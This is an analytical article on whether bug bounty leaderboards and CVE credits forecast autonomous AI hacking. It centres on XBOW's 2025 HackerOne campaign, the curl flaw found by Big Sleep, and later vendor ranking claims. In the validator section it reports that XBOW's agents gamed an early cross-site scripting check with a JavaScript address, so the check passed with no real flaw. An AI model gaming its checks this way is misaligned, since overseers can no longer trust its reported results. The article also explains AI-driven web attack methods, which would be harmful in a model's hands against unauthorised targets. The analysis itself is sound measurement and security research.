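# Bug bounty rankings and vulnerability credits as leading indicators of autonomous AI hacking

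## Bug bounties, vulnerability credits and what makes a leading indicator

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets a person do what the software should prevent, such as reading a stranger's messages or taking over a server. An exploit is working code or a set of steps that turns the flaw into an actual breach. Many people hunt for flaws legally and report them to whoever maintains the software, and their work leaves a public record. Companies that run reporting platforms rank the hunters on leaderboards, and software makers credit the finder by name when they announce a fix. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier and can also include the finder's name.

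AI systems have appeared in bug bounty rankings and vulnerability credits since 2024. Some observers read this as an early sign of autonomous offence, in which an AI system finds and exploits weaknesses in real targets with little or no human direction. They are treating these records as a leading indicator, a measurable signal that moves before the event it is used to forecast. For example, builders apply for permits before they build, so a jump in permits tends to come before a jump in new houses. The order of flaws and attacks is much less obvious, and working it out starts with knowing what is counted in the records.

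### From discovery to credit

On 11 August 2025, Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws, reported a bug to the maintainers of curl, a tool and code library that many applications use to move data across the internet. The curl project's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025) describes the bug. A website can set a cookie (a small piece of stored data, often a login token) over an encrypted connection and mark it as secure. If the unencrypted version of the same site then tries to set a cookie with the same name and the path "/", curl should ignore it. Instead, an error in the path comparison made curl read memory past the end of a buffer. Depending on the data there, curl either crashed or let the insecure site overwrite the secure cookie.

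The next step is triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new and serious. The curl report went through HackerOne, a company that runs a platform for such reports, and HackerOne's *Report States* sets out how reports end. A report starts as "new", becomes "triaged" once reviewers have validated it, and closes as "resolved" after the fix. Others close as duplicate, informative, not applicable or spam, and the hunter's reputation score depends on the outcome. A duplicate can describe a real and dangerous flaw that somebody else reported first. "Informative" often means that the information is valid but the organisation has decided to accept the risk, or that the target was out of scope. So acceptance depends on what the programme wants and who reported the flaw first, as well as on whether the finder was right.

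Reviewers also rate severity as low, medium, high or critical, usually with CVSS, a scoring standard that runs from 0 to 10. Ratings of the same flaw can differ. curl's maintainers rated the cookie flaw Low because an attacker would need to control the unencrypted site or intercept traffic, and could not choose what was in the neighbouring memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), an entry for the same flaw in a public vulnerability database, lists a score of 7.5, which is High. That score is based on a remote attacker who needs no privileges, no help from a user and no special conditions. A count of "high-severity flaws found by AI" could therefore include or omit this flaw depending on the database used.

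The flaw then needs an identifier, which a CVE numbering authority assigns. Many of these authorities are software makers, and some are research groups or bug bounty companies. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority whose scope fits best gets the first chance to assign the identifier, and that is often the maker of the faulty product. curl is its own authority. OpenCVE's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025) shows that curl reserved the identifier on 16 August, five days after the report arrived.

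Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote the patch. The project released the fixed version and the advisory on 10 September, thirty days after the report, and knew of no active exploitation. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), lists a $505 award and names Google Big Sleep in its credits, the field people use to count AI credits.

Many flaws never receive a CVE identifier. The CVE Program expects an authority to assign one when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when somebody other than the supplier has to act on it. A flaw in a company's own website, which the company can fix for everyone at once, may meet neither condition. It can still earn points on a leaderboard, so leaderboards and CVE credits cover different sets of flaws. Naming the finder is optional. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026),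 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and four partner bodies advise suppliers to credit researchers only with their permission, and to consider taking anonymous reports.

### Programmes that pay and programmes that do not

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports, while a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) usually pays nothing. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* compares a VDP to a "see something, say something" notice that explains how to report a vulnerability and includes a promise not to take legal action against finders. Bounty programmes add a list of rewards and response targets. They can also be private, in which case the public may see little of what they find.

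Whether a programme pays affects how much a count of valid reports shows about skill. According to HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP*, unpaid programmes can open a wider range of systems to testing but draw less attention, in large part because there is no bounty. A hunter who works through them is therefore likely to meet less competition and find more flaws that nobody has looked for. An AI system that can run continuously and needs no payment could accumulate valid reports there without outperforming any skilled person where hunters compete. Its count could also rise because more systems are being opened to testing. CISA notes that a US directive obliges federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the same duty on suppliers operating in the EU.

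### Where the public record stops

An attack runs through roughly five steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis written with advice from experts whom more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated, describe a similar chain that runs from reconnaissance through exploitation to the attacker's objective. Set beside the disclosure route, the chain looks like this:

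| Step | What the attacker does | What bounty and CVE records hold |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Spots a suspected flaw | The flaw, the product, often the finder |
| Confirm | Shows that the flaw is real | The outcome of triage, sometimes a proof of concept |
| Exploit | Builds something that gains an advantage from the flaw | At most a limited demonstration |
| Break in | Uses it on a live system, keeps access, moves to other machines | Nothing |
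| Reach a goal | Steals data, extorts money, destroys systems | Nothing |

The bottom two rows are empty because the rules forbid honest hunters to take those steps. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* permits exploits only as far as needed to confirm a flaw. It bans stealing data, keeping a persistent foothold and using one machine to reach others. *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre for flaw reports, contains much the same bans. An AI system that obeyed these rules would have the same public record whether it was superb or hopeless at the last two steps.

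Those steps call for different skills. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research up to early 2026 and reported that AI systems on long attack sequences ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. Models have improved quickly since then. Even a system with all of those failings can be excellent at finding a bad memory access by reading code.

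AI-run attacks could also multiply without adding to anyone's vulnerability credits, because attackers do not need new flaws. They can steal passwords or use published flaws on machines whose owners have not updated them. Bengio and colleagues cite state-linked groups using AI to analyse flaws that were already public.

### Why people use these records anyway

The other evidence also has flaws. Developers usually measure hacking ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and Bengio and colleagues list ways the scores can be too high or too low. Scores are inflated when a model has seen the test in training, a known problem in neighbouring fields. In an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of a popular software-repair benchmark in which models showed up to 35% word-for-word overlap with the test problems,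 against 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to draw out what it can do. Outside groups have reportedly found more hacking ability in some models than pre-release testing did by improving the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

Most tests also check one skill at a time, and results from tests that provide the source code do not carry over reliably to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. Competition results can also overstate ability. Bengio and colleagues mention one AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level hacking contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one.

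Even when real attacks are reported, it is seldom possible to say with confidence that AI caused a rise in attacks, since defenders may have become better at noticing them.

Bug bounty and vulnerability credit records are better evidence of discovery skill than benchmark scores because they avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. The software is real, and a flaw that nobody knew about cannot have been in the training data with its answer attached. A maintainer with no stake in the AI's success also had to agree that the flaw existed.

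Bug bounty rankings and vulnerability credits count the flaws a system found but not the ones it missed. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers planted flaws in real software, so they could calculate that one system had found 77% of them. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws curl contains, so nobody can calculate that percentage for a system that searches it.

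### Four tests

The public numbers differ a good deal in what they count, so it helps to put the same four questions to each.

A leading indicator should track capability rather than effort. A leaderboard score or credit total rises when a system gets better at finding flaws, but it also rises when the system's owner rents more computers, hires more people to check the output or points the system at more software. To be useful, the number needs to come with some measure of these inputs, such as money spent, machine time or targets searched, but few numbers do.

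*Does its definition stay fixed?* Even what counts as one flaw is a matter of convention. The CVE Program tells authorities to give separate identifiers to flaws that can be fixed independently, and a single identifier when one error occurs only because of another. An authority should assign one identifier if it is unsure whether two problems are independently fixable, but separate identifiers if it is unsure whether two affected products share the faulty code. If it still cannot decide after an honest effort, it should lean towards assigning an identifier. The program expects authorities to use judgement throughout, and there is no reason to think they all judge alike. It has also revised the rules twice since May 2024. The edition in force since 25 August 2026 has new guidance on when an insecure default setting counts as a flaw. Revisions do not apply to older entries, so a chart that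 spans that date combines counts made under slightly different rules.

Severity counts have a similar problem. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that the US National Vulnerability Database, which many people rely on for severity ratings, focuses its analysis on flaws known to be exploited and on flaws in software that the federal government uses or in certain critical software. For other flaws, the only score may be one supplied by the authority or a third party.

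It can be hard to separate AI's part from people's in a vulnerability credit. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2025-9086* credits Big Sleep with finding the cookie flaw and Stenberg with developing the fix. That is unusually clear, but it doesn't show who chose curl as a target, who discarded the false alarms or who wrote the report. Credits can also understate AI's part, when a person relies heavily on a model and takes sole credit. Whether hacking is autonomous depends on how little human direction the system needs, so a credit that omits the human hours is only weak evidence about it.

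A leading indicator has to move before attacks do, and discovery credits may not, because disclosure is deliberately delayed. The public learned of Big Sleep's find thirty days after curl did. An attacker with an equally good tool would have had no reason to wait, and CISA warns against long embargoes because malicious actors may discover the same flaw independently. Credits could therefore rise after the attacks they are supposed to predict, or at the same time, if attackers and defenders got the same new model in the same week. A surge in credits might also come before a fall in attacks, because a flaw is no use to attackers once users install the fix.

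A number can fail one of these tests and still be informative. For example, a total that tracks effort at least shows that somebody thinks the effort is worth paying for.

### What a count is made of

The first test is the one that readers of leaderboards most often skip, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters. The following decomposition is this reference's own, a piece of bookkeeping rather than a model from the literature:

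credited flaws = targets searched × flaws per target × share detected × share accepted × share credited to AI

"Share detected" is the fraction of existing flaws that the search finds, and it comes closest to what people mean by capability. "Share accepted" is the fraction of those found flaws that passes triage and is recorded. "Share credited to AI" is the fraction of accepted flaws whose record names an AI system.

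In a hypothetical example, a team uses one model to search 1,000 open-source projects with 20 flaws each. The model detects 5% of the flaws, or 1,000 in total. Maintainers accept 60% of these, and half of the accepted flaws carry an AI credit, so the public count is 300. The next year, the team doubles its budget and searches 2,000 similar projects with the same model.

| | Targets | Flaws per target | Detected | Accepted | Credited to AI | Count |
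|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 60% | 50% | 300 |
| Spending doubles | 2,000 | 20 | 5% | 60% | 50% | 600 |
| Detection doubles instead | 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 60% | 50% | 600 |
| Naming doubles instead | 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 60% | 100% | 600 |

The count has doubled even though the model hasn't improved. An outside observer couldn't distinguish that year from one in which the model became twice as good at detection, or one in which the only change was that the team started naming its AI in every credit.

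Cost per accepted flaw helps to distinguish better detection from more spending or more frequent naming. Suppose each project costs $100 to search. In the first year the team pays about $167 for each accepted flaw, whoever gets the credit. That figure stays the same if spending or naming doubles, but falls to about $83 if detection doubles. Cost per *credited* flaw is a worse guide because it also halves if naming doubles.

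In real cases, the factors affect each other. The team could have spent its extra money on searching the same 1,000 projects twice. If each pass independently has a 5% chance of catching any given flaw, two passes catch 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the flaws, which brings the count to 585. The detection rate nearly doubles with no change in the model, so it means little without the number of passes. Flaws per target will also change, because maintainers fix what the search finds and the easy flaws are found first.

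Growth in effort can still be a concern. If the price of a search fell from $100 to $50, the team could cover 2,000 projects on its old budget, even if the model were no better at detection. An attacker paying the same price could also run twice as many searches.

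## XBOW's rise to the top of HackerOne in 2025

Oege de Moor, who previously led a research group at GitHub, founded the start-up XBOW to build an AI system that tests websites by attacking them. In June 2025 the system reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, no autonomous system had done that before. In August Nico Waisman, the company's head of security, announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that the system had also ranked first globally for the second quarter. He argued that this proved an AI could perform at the highest level of security research.

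In February, *Welcome, Hackbots*, by HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins, quoted XBOW's developers as saying they had submitted 65 reports since September, including 20 critical ones, and had reached 11th place in the US. By late June, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, at least 885 of them in the previous 90 days, or about ten a day.

HackerOne ranks hunters by reputation, a running total of points, so a hunter can reach the top with a few outstanding finds or many ordinary ones. Whether Waisman's conclusion holds depends on which XBOW did.

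### Choosing targets and attacking them

XBOW had already done well on practice puzzles and on open-source web applications, whose source code it could read. Hackers asked how it would do on live commercial sites, where an outsider sees only the site's responses. Bug bounty programmes gave the company a legal way to find out, on systems ranging from the latest technology to 30-year-old software. Testing live sites from the outside made the campaign closer to a real attack than a search through the published code of a project such as curl.

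HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of possible targets, too many for a start-up to attack, so XBOW built software to pick the promising ones. It used language models, with some manual help, to read each programme's rules and extract the web addresses that hunters were allowed to test. This did not always work, and one programme removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners. The software then looked for further subdomains and scored each site on signals such as its login forms, underlying technology, number of reachable pages and firewall protection.

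Large companies often run many near-copies of the same site, for example to test changes. A flaw in one copy probably exists in the others, so attacking all of them wastes money. XBOW grouped the copies by content, using SimHash, which gives similar documents similar fingerprints, and compared screenshots in much the same way.

XBOW wrote that it wanted the targets with the best return on investment. That is sensible for a business, but it makes the ranking harder to interpret because part of XBOW's score came from choosing targets well.

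In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, De Moor described how XBOW attacks a target. A person gives it a web address and perhaps login details, and the system then works alone until it reports its exploits. Each task has a time limit. If a task takes more than 100 attempts, engineers treat that as a sign that the system needs adjusting. According to Waisman, the company tested every new capability on HackerOne as soon as it had built it, so the system changed somewhat during the campaign.

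A human expert also had to investigate and confirm each flaw before submitting it, because the hackbot rules that Prins announced in February did not yet allow AI systems to work on HackerOne fully autonomously. XBOW described its findings as fully automated and said its security team had reviewed them to comply with this policy, and both statements can be true. But the company did not publish how many findings its reviewers discarded or how many hours they spent. If they discarded half, XBOW's acceptance rate depended heavily on their judgement. HackerOne (2025) nevertheless used the heading "Fully autonomous Hackbots emerge" when it announced its annual figures that October.

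### Validators

Most AI bug hunters struggle more to tell real flaws from false alarms than to find suspicious behaviour. XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explained why in his talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), using the example of testing for a rare disease. The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose one in 10,000 places on a website has a real flaw, and a model judges each place correctly 99% of the time. Out of a million places, 100 have flaws and the model flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of the places it flags have real flaws.

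XBOW's answer was the validator, an automatic check on each suspected flaw. Some validators used a language model, but Dolan-Gavitt's talk was about those that did not, which require the AI agent to supply evidence that ordinary code can test. One example is the validator for cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. If a search page repeats a visitor's query without neutralising any code in it, an attacker can hide code in a link to that page, and the browser of anyone who clicks will run the code as though it came from the site. To prove such a flaw, XBOW's agent supplies the link. The validator opens it in an automated browser and checks that a message box with the expected text appears on the right site.

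For a suspected SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a site's database, the agent can supply two requests: one that should make the database pause for one second, and another that should make it pause for five. The validator sends both and times the replies.

The agents sometimes cheated. An early version of the XSS validator did not check the type of address it opened, so an agent supplied one that was itself JavaScript code. The browser ran the code and the check passed, although the website had no flaw.

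The strongest validators need help from the target's owner. Testers can hide a secret string in a place that outsiders should not be able to read, and an agent that returns the string has certainly broken in. XBOW could do this with its own copies of open-source software but not on a stranger's server. That left it with the checks that work from outside:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Can software confirm it from outside? |
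|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Attacker's code runs in another user's browser | Yes |
| Open redirect | A link to a trusted site sends the visitor elsewhere | Yes |
| Cache poisoning | The site stores a bad copy of a page and serves it to others | Yes |
| SQL injection, reading server files, running code on the server, making the server send requests | Attacker reaches the database, files or internal network | Partly, with somewhat more false alarms |
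| Access control and business logic | The site lets the wrong person do something, or allows steps its designers did not intend | Rarely |

Business logic flaws are hard to find because no general test can recognise them. If a shop lets a customer apply the same refund twice, every page may load normally and no strange code runs, so a tester has to know that the shop meant to pay only once.

In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins singled out validators as XBOW's distinctive contribution, at a time when HackerOne was receiving more AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws. But validators also limit what the system can safely submit, which favours the top rows of the table.

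### What happened to the 1,060 reports

XBOW published this breakdown in June 2025:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New | 33 |
| Awaiting the programme's review | 125 |

These add up to 1,044, a few short of the stated total. Programmes had ruled on 886 of them and accepted 433 of those (the resolved and triaged ones), or 49%.

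In the same post, the company claimed that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable security issue. But by its own figures, owners had not yet decided on 158 of the reports and had closed 209 as needing no action.

More defensibly, De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had validated every bug it reported and that its false-positive rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. The breakdown fits that quite well. Only 36 of the 886 decided reports (4%) were labeled "not applicable", meaning they contained no valid, reproducible issue, and XBOW's staff had closed most of those themselves. Adding the duplicates to the accepted reports gives 641 (72%), which is arguably a fairer measure of technical skill than 49%, since duplicates are often real flaws.

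The informative reports are harder to interpret. According to the company, many came from programmes that exclude certain flaws, such as cache poisoning or mistakes in another supplier's software. Under HackerOne's published definitions, a report also closes as informative if the hunter does not answer a request for more information within 30 days, so the label does not guarantee that anyone confirmed the flaw. Dolan-Gavitt said that a validated finding can also fail because the software is designed to behave that way. Some home storage applications, for example, let users read any file on the server. A validator would correctly detect that an outsider can read the files, but the maker would not consider it a flaw.

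Acceptance also varied a great deal between programmes. In *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter found that Walt Disney had accepted 22 of XBOW's 24 closed reports, while AT&T had accepted 3 of 43. Another noted that Disney's programme paid nothing and AT&T's paid up to $5,000, which would fit the idea that unpaid programmes have more easy flaws left. A third replied that Disney's programme covered far more systems and that AT&T's rules excluded more kinds of report. Two programmes are too few to explain the difference, but they show that XBOW's acceptance rate depended heavily on which programmes the company chose.

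XBOW reported that, over the previous 90 days, programme owners had classified its submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Those 885 ratings are more than twice the number of reports that owners had accepted in the whole campaign, so at least 452 of the rated reports were duplicates, informative, not applicable or still undecided. Some of the 54 critical ratings may therefore belong to reports that owners had not accepted.

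Critical reports made up 31% of XBOW's first 65 but only 6% of the 885. If the two counts used similar standards, the extra volume came mainly from milder flaws. Even so, a third of XBOW's later reports were rated high or critical, compared with about 28% of all valid reports on the platform in the year to June 2025, calculated from the totals in HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025). The comparison somewhat favors XBOW, because its figure includes reports that owners did not accept, but it is still evidence that the campaign found more than trivial bugs.

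### How reports become a rank

HackerOne's *Reputation* sets out how hunters gain and lose points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Programme accepts the report | +7 |
| Duplicate of an unpublished report that the programme goes on to resolve | +2 |
| Informative | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5, or 0 if the hunter closes it |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty at least one standard deviation above the programme's average | +50 |
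| Bounty above average, but by less than that | +25 |
| Bounty at the average, or up to one standard deviation below it | +15 |
| Bounty further below average | +10 |

An accepted report earns 7 points plus up to 50 for its bounty, so the best-paid flaws earn 57 points each. XBOW's 433 accepted reports earned 3,031 points before any bounties. A human hunter would need about 53 of the best-paid flaws to match that. Duplicates could have added up to 416 points to XBOW's total. XBOW did not publish its individual bounties, so outsiders cannot calculate its full score.

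HackerOne scores each bounty against the programme's average, so a $500 bounty from a programme that usually pays $200 can earn 50 points, while a $5,000 bounty from one that usually pays $6,000 earns at most 15. The scoring doesn't adjust for how difficult the programme is.

HackerOne recognised the weakness of a running total years ago. Its *Expanding Reputation* acknowledges that the score "occasionally obscured quality over quantity" and introduces two averages to accompany it. *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as the average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and Impact as the average reputation per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50. In the company's example, Alice and Bob both have 141 points, which hides the fact that Alice is the better hunter. Her Signal is 4.6 to Bob's 2.09, and her Impact is 15.83 to his 9.5.

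Signal doesn't solve the problem for a case like XBOW's, because it ignores duplicates and informative reports. A high Signal mostly means that a hunter rarely submits reports that programmes reject as not applicable. If all 36 of XBOW's not-applicable reports counted against it, its Signal would be (433 × 7 − 36 × 5) ÷ 469, or about 6.1 out of 7, even though programmes had accepted fewer than half of the reports they had decided. If HackerOne leaves out triaged reports until the owner fixes the flaw, the result is 4.4.

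Impact is a better guide to what XBOW found. Prins told CyberScoop that some hunters make a living from many small bugs and others from a few critical ones, and that XBOW resembled the first group, with a score of around 17. The article calls this a reputation score, but it is almost certainly XBOW's Impact, because a total of 17 points would be too low to lead a leaderboard. An average of 17 points is just above the 15 awarded for a bounty at or slightly below a programme's average. Impact excludes unpaid programmes, so the figure covers only the part of XBOW's work that earned money.

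A different formula might have produced a different winner. HackerOne's *90 Day Leaderboard*, an older help page, describes a ranking that multiplies a hunter's reputation by their percentiles for Signal and Impact. Under that formula, a high-volume hunter with 3,000 points, at the 90th percentile for Signal and the 40th for Impact, would score 3,000 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 1,080. A more selective hunter with 1,500 points, at the 90th percentile for both, would score 1,215 and rank higher.

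### Whether unpaid reports counted

According to XBOW, most of its 303 triaged reports came from unpaid vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs). At 7 points each, the 303 reports account for 2,121 of the 3,031 acceptance points. The total therefore depends heavily on whether reports to VDPs earned reputation in 2025.

HackerOne changed its reputation rules at some point. The version online in early 2026 applies the points table to bounty programmes and challenges, and gives no reputation for reports to a category it calls Essential VDPs. An older, undated copy of HackerOne's *Reputation* has the same points for each outcome but doesn't exclude VDPs. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* describes a reputation ranking that users can filter to show VDPs, bounty programmes or both, which would make no sense if VDP reports earned nothing. Prins mentioned the division between bounty and VDP rankings as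 already existing in his mid-2025 review.

So unpaid reports probably counted towards XBOW's first place, at least on the combined board. The main uncertainties are the date of the Essential VDP rule and how many of XBOW's reports it would have covered.

Reports to unpaid programmes may well have decided XBOW's first place. TechSpot's *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard* put XBOW's score nearly 25% above that of its closest human competitor. Losing a little over a fifth of its points would therefore have dropped XBOW to second, unless the competitor also relied on unpaid programmes. Unpaid reports could plausibly have supplied that share, but XBOW's bounty points are unpublished, so we can't be sure.

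HackerOne has since put less weight on VDP reports in at least one scheme. Its *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*, which began in September 2025, has a separate points system that gives no points for them.

### A preference for flaws that are easy to check

XBOW listed many types of flaws in its announcement, including some that let an attacker run code on a server, but it did not publish how many there were of each type. The best-known estimate comes second-hand from a competitor, who wrote in 2026 that a colleague had used the leaderboard's category filter while XBOW was on top and found that cross-site scripting (XSS) accounted for about 90% of XBOW's score. The method is plausible because the leaderboard can be filtered by XSS, but the original figures are no longer easy to check.

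HackerOne's own data are consistent with this. Williams reported in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that hackbots had made more than 1,100 submissions. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of the valid ones were for XSS. Across all valid reports on HackerOne in the same year, XSS made up about 16% (13,197 of 84,900).

These hackbot figures are probably mostly about XBOW. They cover July 2024 to June 2025, and XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by 24 June. According to Expert Insights' *HackerOne*, a news summary of the annual report, only six hackbots submitted anything. The acceptance figures also fit. If programmes later accepted half of XBOW's 158 undecided reports, it would have had about 512 valid reports, most of the roughly 560 that HackerOne counted from hackbots. The 78% is therefore good evidence about XBOW and weak evidence about AI bug hunters in general.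 Citing XBOW's ranking and HackerOne's hackbot figures as separate signs of progress largely counts the same reports twice.

The 560 valid reports from all hackbots together were only 0.7% of the valid reports on HackerOne that year. An AI system could still top the leaderboard because the ranking compares individual accounts, and human hackers' reports were spread across thousands of them.

XBOW may have reported so much XSS because its underlying models were better at finding it, or because it submitted what its validators could check. Dolan-Gavitt's results from the open-source tests help to separate these explanations, because XBOW could confirm a wider range of flaws there by reading the code and hiding secret strings on the servers. XSS made up about 52% of the 174 vulnerabilities it reported in those tests, well below the 78% on commercial sites. That share is still high, so the models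 or the software they tested must account for some of the preference. The gap is what one would expect if the validators mattered, but it doesn't cleanly measure their effect, because the open-source applications were different from the commercial sites and XBOW deliberately spread its attacks across several types of flaw.

Security specialists who spoke to CyberScoop made similar points. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said the flaws such systems find vary widely in impact but are relatively easy to test for and to confirm with a program. Amélie Koran, who has worked in security for Walmart and the US government, called the badges on XBOW's profile "surface material" compared with more in-depth campaigns. Prins said these tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. He gave the example of workflow loopholes, which are hard for an AI to find because it has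 to understand what the application is for.

De Moor disagreed and said that XBOW would publish examples of more complex bugs. The company had already mentioned one notable find, a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that employees use to connect to their employer's network. The flaw affected more than 2,000 hosts. A flaw like that could matter more to an attacker than hundreds of XSS flaws, but it would earn at most 57 points on the leaderboard.

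This makes the ranking less reliable as a warning sign. XSS usually lets an attacker run code in one visitor's browser rather than control a server, and the victim often has to click on something first. A system could find thousands of such flaws without being able to take over a company's network. It could also get much better at finding access-control flaws, which matter more to many businesses, yet gain few points because it couldn't confirm them automatically.

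### Bounties and costs

Bounties are another measure of the same work, because programmes generally pay more for flaws they care about. The competitor who relayed the 90% figure also checked XBOW's public profile in 2026 and put its total bounties at under $40,000 since the account opened in February 2024. At the platform's average of $1,090, that is about 37 bounties. XBOW may have received more, smaller bounties, but the total is still modest for an account with at least 433 accepted reports.

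HackerOne put the average researcher's earnings over one year at $39,500 and the median at $13,800. The top earner made $1,079,738. XBOW led the reputation ranking but earned about as much in two years as the average researcher earned in one.

The type of flaw probably explains part of this. Dividing HackerOne's total rewards by its valid reports gives about $635 for each XSS report and $1,265 for each report of an insecure direct object reference. This is an access-control flaw that lets a user see a stranger's data by, for example, changing an account number in a web address. It is among the flaws that validators struggle with. Reports to unpaid programmes, which earned XBOW reputation but no money, probably explain much of the rest.

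De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had so far earned less in bounties than it cost to run, describing it as "quite compute intensive and not cheap". He expected costs to fall. The running cost covers computing but not the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its reports.

An attacker with the same system would not necessarily have lost money as XBOW did. Criminals can earn far more from stolen data or extortion than companies pay in bounties. They also don't need to attack thousands of sites to collect points, since one valuable victim may be enough. XBOW could afford to submit so many reports at a loss because it had investors and because the campaign also produced training data and publicity. An individual who had to cover the computing bill from bounties could not have kept this up for long.

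### The split leaderboard

Hunters complained that a company with investors was competing against individuals. In August 2025 HackerOne divided the leaderboard into individuals and "collectives", a category that included companies with AI systems. Prins told CyberScoop that HackerOne made the change because XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it as well as AI, which many hackers use. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* he said that individual researchers still found most of the high-impact flaws worldwide.

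XBOW stopped trying to climb the ranking that same month. Waisman wrote that the company had answered its question and would concentrate on testing customers' software before release, while still using HackerOne to try experimental features. A later fall in its rank would therefore be weak evidence of a decline in its abilities. Other AI systems have since entered bug bounty rankings, but they compete on a different leaderboard from the one XBOW topped.

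HackerOne has since changed the categories again. The leaderboard now shows individuals by default, and users can switch to businesses or both, according to HackerOne's 2026 help page *Researcher Business Accounts*. AI systems have no category of their own, so a person who leaves most of the work to an AI can be listed as an individual, and XBOW is listed with firms of human testers as a business.

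## AI systems on bug bounty rankings since XBOW

After HackerOne split its leaderboard in August 2025, at least three more companies announced that their AI systems had come first on some version of it. Individual hunters still led the rankings on other platforms. These results are compatible because HackerOne has many leaderboards and most individual hunters now use AI too.

### Three more claims to first place

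HACKBOX.AI is a Singaporean product for penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find weak points). A company press release, *AI Penetration Testing Tool HACKBOX.AI Secures First Place in HackerOne's Q4 Rankings* (2026), claimed first place in HackerOne's "monthly overall rankings" for the fourth quarter of 2025. It is unclear which ranking HACKBOX.AI led, because the release refers to both a monthly ranking and a quarter, and the company gave no score, number of reports or filter settings.

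FireCompass (2026), which also sells AI penetration testing, gave far more detail about its run on HackerOne. The run began in April 2026 and cost about $5,000 a month. The company placed third for the second quarter among US businesses testing web applications. On 17 July, just over two weeks into the next quarter, it ranked second in that group for reputation from high and critical reports, ahead of XBOW, and first among newcomers. FireCompass calls these results "point-in-time peaks" in its blog post. Eleven days later, it described them as "the world's top 3" in a press release, but noted that HackerOne had not verified the release.

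Shinobi (2026), a third seller, claimed first place on the business leaderboard in August. All of these results are the vendors' own claims:

| Company | Claimed place | Ranking | Period or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACKBOX.AI | 1st | "Overall", filters not stated | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| FireCompass | 3rd | US businesses, web applications | Second quarter of 2026 |
| FireCompass | 2nd | Same group, high and critical reports only | 17 July 2026 |
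| FireCompass | 1st | Same group, newcomers only | 17 July 2026 |
| Shinobi | 1st | Businesses, other filters not stated | 10 August 2026 |

### How one leaderboard has dozens of winners

HackerOne once ranked hackers only by total reputation. HackerOne's *Announcing new leaderboards* introduced several more rankings. According to the company's help page, users can now rank hackers by total reputation, reputation from high and critical reports, reputation in any of eight categories of flaw, reputation among newcomers, or votes for their published reports. They can view nearly all of these for paying programmes, unpaid programmes or both, which makes 35 rankings. Separate lists for individuals and companies double that to 70. Since the boards reset every quarter, there are 280 first places a year, before filtering by country or type of target.

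A company that checks the rankings often and announces only its best moment therefore has a good chance of coming first in one of them. The chance is better early in a quarter, when nobody has many points. By 17 July, FireCompass had filed only 17 high or critical reports that quarter. Its lead over XBOW also means little, because XBOW had stopped trying to climb the rankings almost a year earlier.

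Even holding a place for a full quarter may not require many points. FireCompass filed 150 reports from April to June, and programmes had accepted 19 of them. Those 19 were worth 133 points before bounties and at most 1,083 with them. XBOW's 433 accepted reports in 2025 earned 3,031 points before bounties. FireCompass's third place probably reflects how few US businesses were competing more than how its system compares with XBOW's.

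### Freelancers at the top of the individual rankings

*be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that XBOW's success should have led to many more like it. According to the essay, XBOW made most of its finds when the best available model was o3-mini. By early 2026, models were much better, more companies had entered the field, and the software needed to copy XBOW was easier to get. If AI had matched the best hunters, companies should have dominated the rankings. Instead, much the same freelancers were on top as before, and the author had the impression that they still did most of the work themselves.

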